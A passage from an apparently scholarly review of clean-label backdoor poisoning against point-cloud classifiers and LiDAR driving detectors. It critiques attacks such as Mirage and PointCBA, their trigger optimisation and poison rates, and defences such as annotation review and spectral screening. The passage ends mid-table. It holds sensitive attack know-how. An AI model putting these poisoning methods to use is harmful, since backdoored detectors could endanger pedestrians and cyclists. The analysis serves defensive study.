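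Both detectors also limit how many points they keep per cell, so a dense trigger can displace points from the real object. Suppose a pillar keeps at most 32 points, and 8 points from a pedestrian and 72 from a trigger fall inside it. A random choice of 32 keeps only about 3 of the pedestrian's points. This could happen in any detector with such a limit, even one that has not been poisoned.

### What a clean label means for a box

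An attacker can falsify a scene's annotations by changing an object's class or by moving, resizing or deleting its box. Cheng, Hu and Cheng, who designed a clean-label attack on camera-image detectors in *Attacking by Aligning* (2023), point out that some of these edits are easy to catch by counting. If an attacker deletes a box to teach a detector to ignore an object, there are fewer boxes in the annotation file than objects in the image. Resizing a box doesn't change the count, but the box no longer fits its object.

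A scene's labels are clean if a competent annotator who saw the altered scan would draw the same boxes and assign the same classes. The labels in *Mirage* may not meet this standard, because the cluster starts as a ball 2 m across, standing on the ground at the centre of a car's box. A typical car is about 1.5 m high, so unless the optimisation shrinks the ball considerably, it sticks out about half a metre above the roof, and an annotator might draw a taller box. Parsons and Li state that the labels match what a reviewer would assign, but they report no test with reviewers.

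Segmentation datasets have a label for every point instead of a box around each object. Clean-label poisoning by adding points would be harder to define for these datasets, because each added point needs its own label, and "car" would be a doubtful label for a point on a foreign object.

### How Mirage makes a cluster resemble a car

The attacker wants a detector to report a pedestrian or cyclist carrying the trigger as a car, but doesn't know the detector's architecture or weights. *Mirage* therefore uses a surrogate detector, 3DSSD, which only has to recognise cars. 3DSSD works directly on points rather than pillars or voxels, which make it hard to calculate how a small movement of one point would change the output. Parsons and Li first train the surrogate on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, then continue training it on cars from KITTI, the dataset they use for the attack.

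Next they fill a ball with 250 random points, add it to scans that contain cars, and adjust the points' coordinates to minimise

L = L_class + L_place + L_density

averaged over the scans. L_class is small when the surrogate confidently predicts a car near the cluster. L_place pulls the centre of the predicted box towards the cluster's centre, and L_density rewards the surrogate for proposing several boxes there instead of one fragile one. No term asks for a box with a car's dimensions. The result resembles a car only in the sense that the surrogate responds to it as one, and a person would see a ball of points.

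Parsons and Li poison 16 of the 3,260 training frames by adding the cluster to one car in each, and leave the annotations unchanged. They insert four slightly jittered copies of every point, 1,000 in all, so that the cluster survives the limits on points per cell. The victim then fine-tunes a public PointPillars model, already trained on KITTI, on the altered set. To test the backdoor, they place the cluster on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, with at most one per frame.

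This is closer to MorphNet than to PointCBA, because it adds car-like evidence to a car that a trained detector would usually recognise anyway. As with MorphNet, training should do little to strengthen the trigger. Starting from a finished checkpoint weakens the attack further, because the network has already learned to recognise cars. Cars with few points could be an exception, since a distant car can be hard to recognise even without tampering. But Parsons and Li take the first 16 frames in their ordering rather than selecting frames with such cars.

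### Results on PointPillars

Parsons and Li compare the optimised cluster with a random one that has the same size and number of points. They train each victim detector on data poisoned with the same cluster they later use to test it. An object counts as disrupted if the detector no longer outputs a matching pedestrian or cyclist box. If a car box also appears within 3 m of the cluster, the attack counts as a misclassification. Otherwise, it counts as a disappearance.

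| Result on KITTI | Random cluster | Optimised cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians reported as cars | 29% | 63% |
| Cyclists reported as cars | 55% | 83% |
| Mean reported as cars | 42% | 73% |
| Mean that disappear | 58% | 26% |
| Mean disrupted in total | 100% | 99% |
| Change in clean accuracy | −7.7 points | −6.1 points |

Clean accuracy here is mean average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, then averages the result over the three classes. The original model scored 63.6, and the model poisoned with the optimised cluster scored 57.5.

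Optimisation therefore changes the kind of error but hardly affects how often errors occur. With either cluster, the detector fails on nearly every pedestrian and cyclist, but with the optimised one it more often reports a car in their place. For a vehicle that has to brake for pedestrians, this difference between the two columns might matter less than the near-total failure in both (100% and 99%).

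Parsons and Li attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the extra training, because the random cluster caused a similar loss. That comparison can't separate the effect of extra training from that of the poison, since both models trained on poisoned data. Their wider sweep of 360 settings, with poison rates from 0.1% to 15%, is better evidence for their explanation. The loss stayed between roughly 5 and 9 points throughout, and it would probably have varied more if the poison were the main cause. They don't report a run that continued training on unaltered frames, which would settle the question. Whatever the cause, a developer who retrained a public model and lost six points would have a good reason to go back to the original, which has no backdoor.

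### The missing run on a clean detector

*Mirage* doesn't test the optimised cluster on an unpoisoned PointPillars model, a control that was also missing for MorphNet. Comparing it with a random cluster shows what optimising the points adds once both models have been poisoned, but this doesn't replace the control, because an optimised cluster might also beat a random one on a clean detector. *Mirage* presents the transfer from 3DSSD to PointPillars as a strength of the method, but a cluster that transfers that well could also fool a clean PointPillars model.

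The 16 poisoned frames could therefore account for nearly all of the 73% or for very little of it.

In the sweep, the misclassification rate rises with the poison rate and levels off at around 5 to 10%, which suggests that the poison contributes a little. Total disruption varies much less and exceeds 80% in most settings. Disappearances are most common at the lowest poison rates, where 0.1% means about three altered frames. The 1,000 extra points on top of a sparse pedestrian probably disrupt detection by themselves, since three frames are unlikely to have trained the detector to miss nearly every pedestrian with a ball.

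Some of these objects might also have been missed without any cluster. Parsons and Li chose them from the annotations and didn't report how often the detector missed the same objects in unaltered scans. When they used a different trigger, 250 points arranged in a box with a car's proportions, and poisoned 2% of the training set, only 44% of the objects were disrupted, compared with 97% for the ball. Any object that the detector misses anyway should count as disrupted with either shape, so ordinary misses probably account for no more than about 44% of the objects. The rest of the ball's effect seems to come from packing so many points into a small space.

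In the same test, the detector reported only 26% of the objects carrying the box as cars, compared with 61% for the ball, even though the optimiser for the box had extra guidance about car dimensions. This makes it less likely that the trigger works by imitating a car's shape.

### How loosely the attack has to succeed

A car box can count as a success even if it is 3 m from the cluster, where it might look like a separate vehicle beside the pedestrian. Parsons and Li exclude boxes that overlap a real car. In their shape test, the median distance for the ball was 0.0 m, so at least half of the predicted cars contained the cluster's centre. The loose radius therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 73%, although the shape test used a 2% poison rate and there is no corresponding distance for the random cluster.

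The rule for disruption can count an object as lost even when the detector has found it. An object counts as lost unless a predicted box of its own class reaches an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, where IoU is the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 0.6 m wide and the detector predicts the same box 0.25 m to one side. The shared width is 0.35 m and the combined width is 0.85 m, so the IoU is 0.41 and the result counts as a disruption. A ball 2 m across could easily shift or stretch a box by that much, so "near 100%" may include many pedestrians that the detector still places roughly correctly.

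Each main result comes from a single training run. With 200 test objects, the choice of objects could plausibly produce a gap of about 9 points between the clusters, but is unlikely to explain the observed gap of 31. This estimate does not account for variation between training runs. The ball's success rate was 73% with 0.5% of frames poisoned, 61% with 2% (in the shape test), and 83% with 5%. If the other settings were the same, the 12-point drop between 0.5% and 2% looks more like noise than an effect of the added poison.

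The 73% also comes from just one of 360 settings. Among the settings with the same fourfold copying of points, the median misclassification rate was 33%. Success stayed low for balls of up to 0.9 m in radius and rose sharply at 1.0 m, the radius in the main experiment. Parsons and Li say they chose the setting because it poisons few frames, and more aggressive settings did score higher. But such a large change in success from a 0.1 m increase in radius needs an explanation. If they optimised one cluster per radius and used it at every poison rate, a cluster that happened to work well could have raised all the results for 1.0 m. Repeating the optimisation from several random starts would show whether it did.

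### Results on SECOND

Parsons and Li change almost all the settings for the test on SECOND. They poison 10% of the frames instead of 0.5%, use a ball with a starting radius of 1.25 m and 1,500 points, and accept a car up to 5 m away. They also raise the IoU threshold for detection to 0.6, which makes disruption easier to achieve. They describe the result as a test of transfer, not a direct comparison with PointPillars.

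| Reported as cars by SECOND | Random cluster | Optimised cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.1 | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| Confidence of at least 0.5 | 8.0% | 25.5% |

At the lower threshold, the random cluster outperforms the optimised one, even though the attacker has far more poison than on PointPillars. It also disrupts more objects in total, 84.0% against 74.5%. At the higher threshold, the optimised cluster produces about three times as many false cars. Parsons and Li conclude that optimisation produces confident errors, while random points mostly produce weak ones that a stricter threshold removes. That is reasonable, and a driving system would probably ignore many boxes with a confidence of 0.1. But the same argument applies to PointPillars, for which the paper gives the 73% and 42% only at the lower threshold. Raising the threshold turns misclassifications into disappearances,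 so the 73% should fall by an unknown amount.

They explain the weaker result by how each detector handles height. PointPillars compresses a ball into a dense spot on its flat grid, where it may resemble a car from above. SECOND retains information about the points' vertical arrangement when it applies its 3D convolutions, and a ball has no car-like structure. The explanation fits the architectures, but the poison rate, trigger and scoring also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of height handling.

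### From added points to a real object

In the conclusion of *Mirage*, Parsons and Li describe an attacker who can't submit data or edit annotations, and only leaves an object where a company's vehicles will scan it. Their formal threat model is broader and allows the attacker to insert altered samples into the dataset. The experiments match the broader model, because the researchers added every point to the files by computer. They say they haven't built the object and leave a physical test to future work.

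They argue that small reflectors on a thin, dark frame could produce such a cluster, and that a pedestrian or bicycle could carry it. They address whether a scanner would register the reflectors, but several features of the simulated cluster would still be hard to reproduce. Its centre lies on the vertical line through the middle of the car's box, so many of the points fall inside the car, where the bodywork would block most of the laser light. Adding points to a file also leaves the object's own points in place, whereas a real reflector would intercept some of the beams that would otherwise reach the object. The simulated cluster also has 1,000 points at every distance, but a real one would produce fewer points the further it was from the scanner.

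The device they illustrate is also much smaller than the one they tested. It has 30 reflectors and a radius of 0.2 m, and they describe it as a trigger for making objects disappear. The main experiment used 250 distinct points and a radius of 1 m, which is too large to wear as a backpack. When they varied the radius, they found little misclassification at small values. A portable version might therefore still hide a cyclist, but the poison seems to matter least for that effect.

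Work on label-changing attacks gives another reason for caution. In *MOBA* (2025), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues argue that digital triggers often fail in the real world because their designers overlook how different materials reflect LiDAR. They designed their trigger around these reflective properties and evaluated it on data collected outdoors. *Mirage* gives each point a random intensity between 0.5 and 1 and never adjusts it, but the reflectors it proposes would produce the sensor's maximum reading. A detector that uses intensity could therefore respond differently to the reflectors than to those points.

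### BadMDA and vehicles that share features

In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange sensor information so that each can detect objects hidden from its own scanner. According to *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), most systems share feature maps, the grids of numbers that a network computes partway through, rather than raw point clouds or finished bounding boxes. Each vehicle combines its partners' maps with its own to predict boxes.

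These systems often need further training when they move to a new environment, a step called domain adaptation. *Move What Matters* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls fast adaptation a fundamental challenge for deployment. BadMDA (Tong Chen, Bowen Du and four colleagues, ACM Multimedia 2025, as listed in the dblp bibliography) inserts a backdoor at this stage.

*Mirage* describes the attacker as one of the cooperating vehicles, which sends the victim crafted feature maps during adaptation. These teach the victim's detector to miss objects when the backdoor is active. The attacker knows the victim's architecture and can access its intermediate features. Parsons and Li consider this unrealistic for mainstream driving systems, where vehicles don't share such information. Such access is more plausible in the setting BadMDA was designed for, because partners have to produce features that the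 victim's network can use. *Mirage* gives no success rate for the attack, so we can't tell from it how well BadMDA works or which of the two poses the greater risk.

BadMDA also fits the term "clean-label" only loosely. The attacker leaves the annotations alone, but the altered sample is a grid of numbers that nobody can label by looking at it. An annotator who checked the victim's own scan would find nothing wrong, because the attacker never changed that scan.

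## What annotation review can and cannot catch

BadMDA's poison never reaches an annotator, but the other clean-label attacks leave altered shapes or scans in the training set, where someone could look at them. The usual reason for expecting reviewers to miss them is a short argument:

1. Annotation review compares each label with the content of its sample.
2. In a clean-label attack, the content still matches the label.
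3. Review therefore passes the poisoned samples.

Clean-label poisoned samples have correct labels, almost by definition, so a reviewer who only confirms or corrects labels would miss them. Other checks don't depend on finding a wrong label. A reviewer can also look through the shapes for anything strange, and a program can search a network's features for unusual samples.

### What reviewers compare

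The original yes-or-no check of ModelNet's labels fits the first premise well. A worker who saw a table with a small ball beside it would presumably have answered "yes" and had no way to mention the ball.

The original annotation review covered the CAD models, before anyone had sampled points from them. If an attacker later alters the point files and republishes them, that review can't catch flipped labels any more than clean-label poison. Only a user who repeats the review on the republished files has a chance of finding either.

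Annotators of driving data confirm each object's class and draw a box around it, so they have to look at its outline in the scan. KITTI also pairs its scans with camera images, so a reviewer who compared the two could notice a cluster of points that an attacker had added only to the scan file. A real object fixed to a car would appear in both, so a reviewer could see it more easily but could also explain it as an ordinary object.

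How carefully companies review their data is harder to establish. *Mirage* states that crowd-sourced annotations pass through review stages designed to flag mismatched labels, and that driving companies tightly control the labels they produce in house, but it cites no source for either practice. Both are plausible, but the paper doesn't indicate how many frames a reviewer sees or whether anyone is told to report strange objects.

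The evidence for the second premise is weaker than it looks because no reviewers took part. Wei and colleagues report the percentage of altered samples whose label disagrees with the true category. It is 100% for all four label-flipping attacks they test and 0% for all three clean-label methods, on every dataset. They treat this as a measure of stealth, but the figures follow from how the attacks work, since an attack that never edits a label scores 0% as long as the original label counts as the truth. It would score 0% even if the altered shape no longer matched its label, so the measure can't show whether people would still agree with the labels.

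### How many labels a reviewer has to check

If a share p of the labels is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong label is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has mislabeled 5% of the samples, a reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen labels has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one wrong label. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the chance is 39.4%. To reach a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to check 59 labels at the higher rate and 598 at the lower. Clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong labels, so the chance of finding one is zero at any poison rate and sample size.

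The first two figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong label. If the reviewer misses half of them, the chances with 100 labels fall to 92.0% and 22.1%. A single wrong label is also weak evidence of poisoning, since ordinary datasets contain honest mistakes. Several wrong labels that all assign the same class would be stronger evidence.

The argument is right about label checking, and a clean-label attacker gains the most from it when the reviewer checks many labels. At a poison rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who checks only 100 labels will probably miss flipped labels too.

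### How many altered samples a reviewer would see

The same formula gives the chance that a review includes an altered sample, whatever its label. That chance varies widely among clean-label attacks, because some concentrate their poison and others spread it thinly.

| Attack | Share altered | Chance of at least one in 10 random samples | Chance in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCBA, tables only | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
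| MorphNet, any class | 30% | 97.2% | Over 99.9% |
| PointNCBW, whole dataset | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| *Mirage*, frames | 0.5% | 4.8% | 39% |

PointCBA is the most exposed to review because all its poisoned samples are in one class. A reviewer wouldn't know the target class in advance, but could view ten shapes from each of ModelNet10's ten classes and be almost certain to see at least one altered table. On average, five of the ten tables would have the sphere, and the chance of seeing it on at least two is 98.9%. One table with a sphere beside it might be an odd CAD model, but five with the same sphere in the same place would be hard to explain that way.

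PointNCBW alters shapes in every class except the target, and at a 1% poisoning rate most classes contain only two or three altered shapes. A reviewer who checks 100 random shapes has about a 26% chance of seeing the sphere at least twice. Spreading the altered shapes across classes should make the watermark harder to spot by eye, though Wei and colleagues don't argue this.

The calculation for *Mirage* assumes that the 16 altered frames could be anywhere among the 3,260. In the published experiment they were the first 16 in the researchers' ordering, so a reviewer who followed that order would see them immediately. An attacker would presumably avoid putting them first. Each altered frame also has the cluster on only one car, so a reviewer could open the frame and still miss the cluster by looking at a different car.

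### Seeing a sample and recognising it as poison

These chances are upper limits on what visual inspection could achieve. Suppose a reviewer who sees an altered table reports it with probability r, independently each time. The chance that ten random tables lead to at least one report is then

1 − (1 − 0.5r)¹⁰

This probability is 99.9% if r is 1, but 40% if r is 0.1 and less than 10% if r is 0.02. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic for a repeated sphere, since a reviewer who notices it once will look for it in the remaining tables. r also depends on the task, and may be close to zero for someone who only has to answer "is this a table?", even when the sphere is clearly visible.

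There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of r for poisoned point clouds. Tian and colleagues call detectability by human inspectors a key metric for clean-label attacks, and suggest that a trigger adapted to each sample should be harder for people to detect. They support this with pictures and Chamfer distances rather than a test with inspectors. Wei and colleagues also rely on pictures. They concede that extremely detailed inspection might reveal their watermark, but consider this nearly impossible in practice because inspecting a large dataset that closely would take too much time and money.

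Manual review may be impractical for a large driving dataset, but it is feasible for ModelNet40, the dataset these papers mainly use. At five seconds each, one person could look at all 9,843 training shapes in under 14 hours. A simple experiment could test whether five seconds is long enough to notice a sphere of 50 points. Reviewers would look through a mixture of clean and altered shapes, once with instructions to confirm the labels and once with instructions to report anything unusual. The experiment would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who reports every slightly odd CAD model would catch the poisoned shapes but flag too many clean ones to be useful.

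Geometric distances are a poor replacement for such a test. Bian and colleagues compare four label-flipping triggers using three distances. The Wasserstein distance measures how far points have to travel to turn one cloud into the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point in either cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other. Their averages on ModelNet40 are below, with a different scale for each column:

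| Trigger | Chamfer | Wasserstein | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.41 | 1.81 | 0.47 |
| 10° rotation | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| IRBA's smooth warp | 0.47 | 2.05 | 0.14 |
| iBA's reconstruction | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

A detached ball is less noticeable than a smooth warp by the first two measures, but more than three times as noticeable by the third. A person would probably also find the ball more noticeable, since it is a separate object and the warp only changes proportions. But the ranking depends on which distance is used, and none of the three accounts for what the reviewer knows about ordinary tables or how many altered samples appear side by side.

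Saliency maps might also help reviewers. Bian and colleagues estimate how much the model's loss would change if each point moved towards the centre of the cloud, then mark the most important 2% of points in red. The ball stands out clearly, while iBA's trigger is too dispersed to locate. The same method might expose the clean-label attacks that insert a sphere. PointNCBW's sphere should matter a lot to the loss, because the trained network relies on it to reject "keyboard". This is an inference from a label-flipping test, and the method requires the defender to train a model on the suspect data first.

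### Screening a network's features

Statistical screening looks for groups of samples that a trained network represents differently from the rest of their class. Tran, Li and Mądry proposed a well-known version for images, spectral signatures, in 2018. It puts the feature vectors of one class into a table with a row for each sample, and subtracts the class average from every row. It then finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the rows xᵢ vary most:

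v = argmax Σ (xᵢ · v)²

Samples with a large value of (xᵢ · v)² are suspected of being poisoned. If the same trigger shifts all the poisoned samples in roughly the same way, that shift should account for much of the variation.

Suppose a class has seven ordinary bottles with features (10, 0) and three poisoned ones with features (10, 5). The average is (10, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, −1.5) for each ordinary bottle and (0, 3.5) for each poisoned one. The direction of greatest variation is (0, 1), and the poisoned bottles rank highest, with scores of 12.25 against 2.25 for the ordinary ones.

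Tian and colleagues applied this kind of screening to MorphNet, with 30% of each class poisoned. They ranked the samples in each class and treated the top half as suspects. On average, 38.03% of the suspects were poisoned (28.9% to 46.1% across classes), compared with the 30% expected in a random half. They conclude that the method doesn't detect their samples well, and contrast this with the figure of about 93.3% that Zhao and colleagues reported for an earlier attack.

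The 93.3% and 38% figures aren't on the same scale. If 30% of a class is poisoned and the suspect half contains every poisoned sample, they make up only 60% of that half. No method could reach 93.3% under these conditions, so that figure must come from a different poison rate or cut-off. Against a maximum of 60%, 38% is still a weak result, but the gap is much smaller than it is against 93.3%.

The suspect half contains about 63% of the poison, compared with 50% for a random half. Deleting the suspect half would lower the share of poison from 30% to about 22%, but it would also discard half the dataset. The share would fall to about 14% in the class where screening worked best and rise slightly, to 31%, in the class where it worked worst.

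The test itself is also in doubt, because Tian and colleagues describe ranking samples by their cosine similarity to the main direction but don't mention subtracting the average first. Without that step, the main direction mostly reflects what the class has in common. In the bottle example, it would be about (0.99, 0.16). The ordinary bottles would have a similarity of 0.99 and the poisoned ones 0.95, so the suspect half would contain no poison. If they did leave out the subtraction, their result is weak evidence of how well the standard method would work against MorphNet.

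They attribute MorphNet's resistance to its trigger, which differs from sample to sample and so leaves no common shift to find. By the same reasoning, a sphere that always sits in the same place should be easier to detect. The poison rate within each class also matters. PointNCBW alters only two or three shapes in most classes, which may be too few to determine the main direction. PointCBA has the opposite problem. If exactly half of a class is shifted by the same amount, the average lies halfway between the two groups, and both get the same score. The defender would see that the class had split in two but not which half was poisoned. Looking at a few samples from each half would probably show which, since only one half has spheres. Nobody appears to have tried combining the scores with this kind of inspection on PointCBA.

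Another method, PointCRT, checks how consistent a model's predictions stay when the input is corrupted in 15 ways. Bian and colleagues tested it on four label-flipping attacks, assuming the defender knew how to insert the trigger and could train the detector on examples. They report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.997 for the ball, 0.960 for IRBA, 0.877 for iBA and 0.760 for the rotation. The AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one.

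PointCRT may work less well on clean-label training data. In a label-flipping attack, a poisoned sample's shape and trigger indicate different classes, and corrupting the sample can reveal which one determines the model's prediction. In PointCBA's poisoned tables, both indicate "table", so the prediction might look normal however the input is corrupted. The conflict would appear only when the attacker later puts the sphere beside a chair. If so, PointCRT would be more useful for checking inputs to a trained model than for cleaning the training set.

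### Tools that search for wrong labels

Tools that search for mislabeled data could expose clean-label attacks that make samples harder to recognise. These tools usually train a network and flag samples with a recorded label to which the network assigns a low probability. They might flag PointCBA's tilted tables or PointNCBW's keyboard-like bottles even though the labels are correct.

Wei and colleagues' plot of the surrogate's features gives some support for this. The selected samples are scattered among their own classes before the alteration and gather near the target class afterwards. If a clean network also placed an altered bottle among the keyboards, its prediction would probably not match the bottle's label. This is an inference about PointNCBW, since Wei and colleagues don't report running such a tool.

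Most disagreements between the network and the labels would come from unpoisoned samples. An unpoisoned PointNet correctly classifies 89.2% of ModelNet40's test shapes. If it did equally well on training shapes it hadn't seen, it would misclassify about 1,060 of the 9,843, compared with at most 98 poisoned samples. But those mistakes would be spread over 40 classes, about 27 per class on average, while the poisoned samples would all look like keyboards. A defender who sorted the flagged samples by the class the network predicted might notice the surplus in the keyboard class.

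The defender would need a network that hadn't learned from the poison, which is difficult when the whole dataset is suspect. The common solution of splitting the data into five parts and checking each part with a network trained on the other four probably wouldn't work here. The network checking a poisoned bottle would already have trained on about 78 other poisoned samples, which teach it that a sphere means "not a keyboard", so it would tend to accept the label "bottle". PointCBA's sphere should have a similar effect, because the other poisoned tables teach the network to associate it with "table".

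A small trusted dataset avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained a filter on one, but it did no better than chance at singling out PointCBA's poisoned samples. Their filter relied on traditional geometric descriptors, whereas PointCBA chooses its rotations to confuse a neural network, so a network trained on clean data might have flagged more of the tilted tables.

MorphNet's poisoned samples should be safer from these tools, since the attack probably pushes each one further towards its own class.

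Even when the tool correctly flags a poisoned sample, the reviewer may return it to the training set. If a bottle is flagged as a possible keyboard, a reviewer who only checks the label will confirm that it is a bottle and put it back. A reviewer who asks why the network classified it as a keyboard might notice the unusual orientation or the sphere. The defender could also delete every flagged sample without review, but on these figures that would remove about 11% of the clean training data, much of it the unusual shapes that a network most needs to learn from.

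### Whether a street scene hides the signal

*Mirage* gives three reasons to expect training-data defences to fail against its cluster. The labels are correct, so there is no mismatch to find. The cluster occupies a small part of a busy scene, so ordinary structure should dilute its effect on any feature vector. And most screening methods are designed for one label and one feature vector per sample, while a detector returns a varying number of boxes. Parsons and Li didn't run any of these defences, and they say a full evaluation was beyond the scope of the work. They also cite MorphNet as an attack built to defeat standard point-cloud defences, although outlier removal largely defeats its basic version.

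The argument about dilution is convincing for a whole scan but weaker for a single object. The 1,000 added points are about 1% of a scan with 100,000. But the annotations already contain a box around every car, so a defender could cut out the points in each box and screen the cars one at a time. If a car normally returns 300 points, the cluster would make up 77% of the points in its box, assuming it lay entirely inside. Parsons and Li say that per-object features would also mix the trigger with benign structure, but most of the mixture would be trigger. Screening by box also removes most of the third difficulty, because each box has one class and can have one feature vector.

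A defender might be able to find poisoned samples without a neural network, by counting points. A car with 1,300 points would be easy to pick out among others with about 300 at the same range, and a reviewer could then compare it with the camera image. This check should work well against points added digitally, but less well against a real device scanned from a distance.

Parsons and Li consider one search of this kind. Their proposed reflectors would produce the sensor's maximum reading, so a defender could look for compact groups of such readings on cars. They reject the idea because traffic signs cause similar readings throughout KITTI and would produce too many false alarms. Limiting the search to the boxes around cars would exclude most traffic signs, but number plates and rear reflectors would remain, and a defender would have to learn what those normally look like. Parsons and Li rate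 the device's visual stealth as "moderate rather than high", and suggest that a passer-by might take it for street furniture or an art installation. An annotator who found one attached to a car might be more curious, but would still label the car correctly.

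## How much success is lost compared with label flipping

Keeping the labels true lets poisoned samples pass a label check, but the backdoor then works less often. The closest measurement of this loss comes from Li and colleagues, who ran a label-flipping attack and PointCBA with the same sphere in the same position. They trained the same four networks from scratch and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three runs. Each cell below gives the ASR with flipped labels first and with true labels second.

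| Network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.5% / 82.5% | 99.3% / 56.8% | 100% / 48.3% |
| PointNet++ | 97.5% / 53.8% | 98.6% / 66.0% | 99.1% / 48.6% |
| DGCNN | 100% / 46.8% | 100% / 50.9% | 99.5% / 66.6% |
| PointCNN | 97.8% / 63.4% | 97.0% / 61.2% | 97.5% / 51.4% |
| Mean gap | 37 points | 40 points | 45 points |

With flipped labels, the ASR never falls below 97.0%. Keeping the labels correct lowers it by 17 to 53 points, and by 41 on average. The 17-point drop, for PointNet on ModelNet10, is an outlier, since the next smallest is 33 points. Clean accuracy differs by at most 0.8 points within any pair, so label flipping achieves the extra success without making the model noticeably worse.

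The label-flipping attacker altered 5% of all training shapes, while PointCBA altered half of the target class. On ModelNet10 these amounts are nearly equal, because the target class, "table", makes up 9.8% of the data, and half of that is 4.9%. On ModelNet40 the target was "toilet". If that dataset has the same training toilets as its ten-category subset, PointCBA altered about 1.7% of the training set, a third of what the label-flipping attacker altered. But the mean gap in success is only three points wider there than on ModelNet10, so the difference in amounts probably explains little of it.

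Keeping the true label lowers ASR by more than the table shows, because PointCBA rotates each shape before adding the sphere and the label-flipping attack doesn't. Without the rotation, the sphere's ASR on PointNet++ was 74 points below the label-flipping result on ModelNet10 and 80 points below it on ShapeNetPart. The optimised rotation raises ASR by about 30 points on each dataset, which makes up roughly two fifths of the loss.

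### The same comparison at a 1% poison rate

Wei and colleagues gave every attack the same poison rate, 1% of the training set. Their results on ModelNet40 were:

| Attack | Labels | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA's sphere | Flipped | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Xiang and colleagues' cluster | Flipped | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| IRBA's smooth warp | Flipped | 80.8% | 88.7% |
| PointBA's rotation | Flipped | 68.8% | 81.9% |
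| PointCBA | True | 31.3% | 50.9% |

PointCBA's success rate is 69 percentage points lower than the label-flipping sphere's on PointNet and 49 lower on PointNet++. The corresponding gaps are 35 and 31 points on ShapeNetPart, and 66 and 46 on PartNet. The mean gap over the six pairs is 49 points, so the loss looks larger when the budgets are equal.

Wei and colleagues report success rates for PointCBA on ModelNet40 that are well below the original 56.8% and 66.0%. They were promoting PointNCBW as a replacement for PointCBA, so a low score for PointCBA helped their case. Differences in setup could also explain the gap, since they altered 98 shapes where Li and colleagues altered about 170, and their target was "keyboard" instead of "toilet". An independent check would be useful, but two later papers, one by Bian and colleagues and *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*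 by Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), reran only the label-flipping attacks from PointBA.

Flipping labels doesn't guarantee near-perfect success either. An attacker who flips labels but replaces the conspicuous sphere with a less visible rotation loses 31 points of attack success on PointNet. That loss is substantial, but less than half of what PointCBA loses by keeping the labels true.

### The limit set by the target class

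Wei and colleagues point out that PointCBA's poison rate can't exceed 1/K in a dataset with K classes of equal size, because the attack alters only shapes from the target class. The limit is 10% for ten classes, 2.5% for 40, and 0.1% for 1,000. The practical limit is probably lower, because an attacker who altered every shape in the target class would leave the network no unaltered examples of that class to learn from, and the victim might notice the model failing on them.

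Real datasets are rarely balanced, so the limit depends on which class the attacker picks. Li and colleagues tried every class of ModelNet10 as the target, using PointNet++ and always altering half of the class for PointCBA:

| Target class | PointCBA's poison rate | PointCBA | Sphere with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 1.35% | 23.1% | 96.6% |
| Desk | 2.5% | 48.7% | 97.5% |
| Dresser | 2.5% | 43.5% | 98.5% |
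| Nightstand | 2.5% | 59.6% | 97.7% |
| Toilet | 4.3% | 46.2% | 97.0% |
| Table | 4.9% | 53.8% | 97.5% |
| Monitor | 5.8% | 51.2% | 97.7% |
| Bed | 6.45% | 63.0% | 97.2% |
| Sofa | 8.5% | 61.2% | 97.8% |
| Chair | 11.1% | 64.5% | 95.8% |

PointCBA's success rate tends to be higher for larger target classes, while label flipping's hardly varies. Li and colleagues describe the correlation as strong and attribute it to the poison rate. It works out at about 0.7, so class size accounts for roughly half of the variation. Desks, dressers and nightstands are equally common, but their success rates differ by up to 16 percentage points. Some of the trend could also be an artefact. If the ASR includes target-class shapes that the model correctly recognises, a class that is also large in the test set would have a higher ASR even without an attack.

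The result for chairs is the best evidence that a bigger poisoning budget can't close the gap. Altering half of the chairs poisons 11.1% of the dataset, more than twice the usual label-flipping budget of 5%, but PointCBA still trails label flipping by 31 points. Altering more of the same class doesn't help much either. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate, PointCBA's ASR rose to about 54% at a rate of 7%. If the target was still "table", a 7% rate means altering about 71% of the tables, for almost the same ASR as altering half of them. Label flipping stayed above 90% at every rate tested.

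Wei and colleagues also tested how the number of categories affects the attack by training PointNet on subsets of ModelNet40. PointCBA's success fell below 40% once a subset had more than 30 categories, whereas PointNCBW's stayed above 80% for every subset. They attribute this to the 1/K limit, but the limit may not be the direct cause. If they kept the poison rate at 1%, as their description suggests, the attacker could reach that rate even with 40 balanced classes. With more categories, the sphere must also outweigh more kinds of shape when the attacker uses it, and this may matter more.

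In another test, however, the attack succeeded more often on the dataset with more categories. With "toilet" as the target and half of the toilets altered, Li and colleagues measured an ASR for PointNet++ of 46.2% on ModelNet10 and 66.0% on ModelNet40. ModelNet40 has four times as many categories and, if the toilets are the same in both datasets, well under half the poison rate. The 1/K limit follows from arithmetic, but how quickly success falls as a dataset gains categories is much less certain and may depend on the network.

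### Whether later attacks closed the gap

Three later clean-label attacks report headline results well above PointCBA's average of 58%:

| Attack | Data altered | What counts as a success | Result | Same trigger on an unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphNet | 30% of shapes, across all classes | Any shape assigned to the chosen class | 82.4% | Not reported |
| PointNCBW | 1% of shapes | A keyboard assigned to any other class | 82.1% | Almost no effect |
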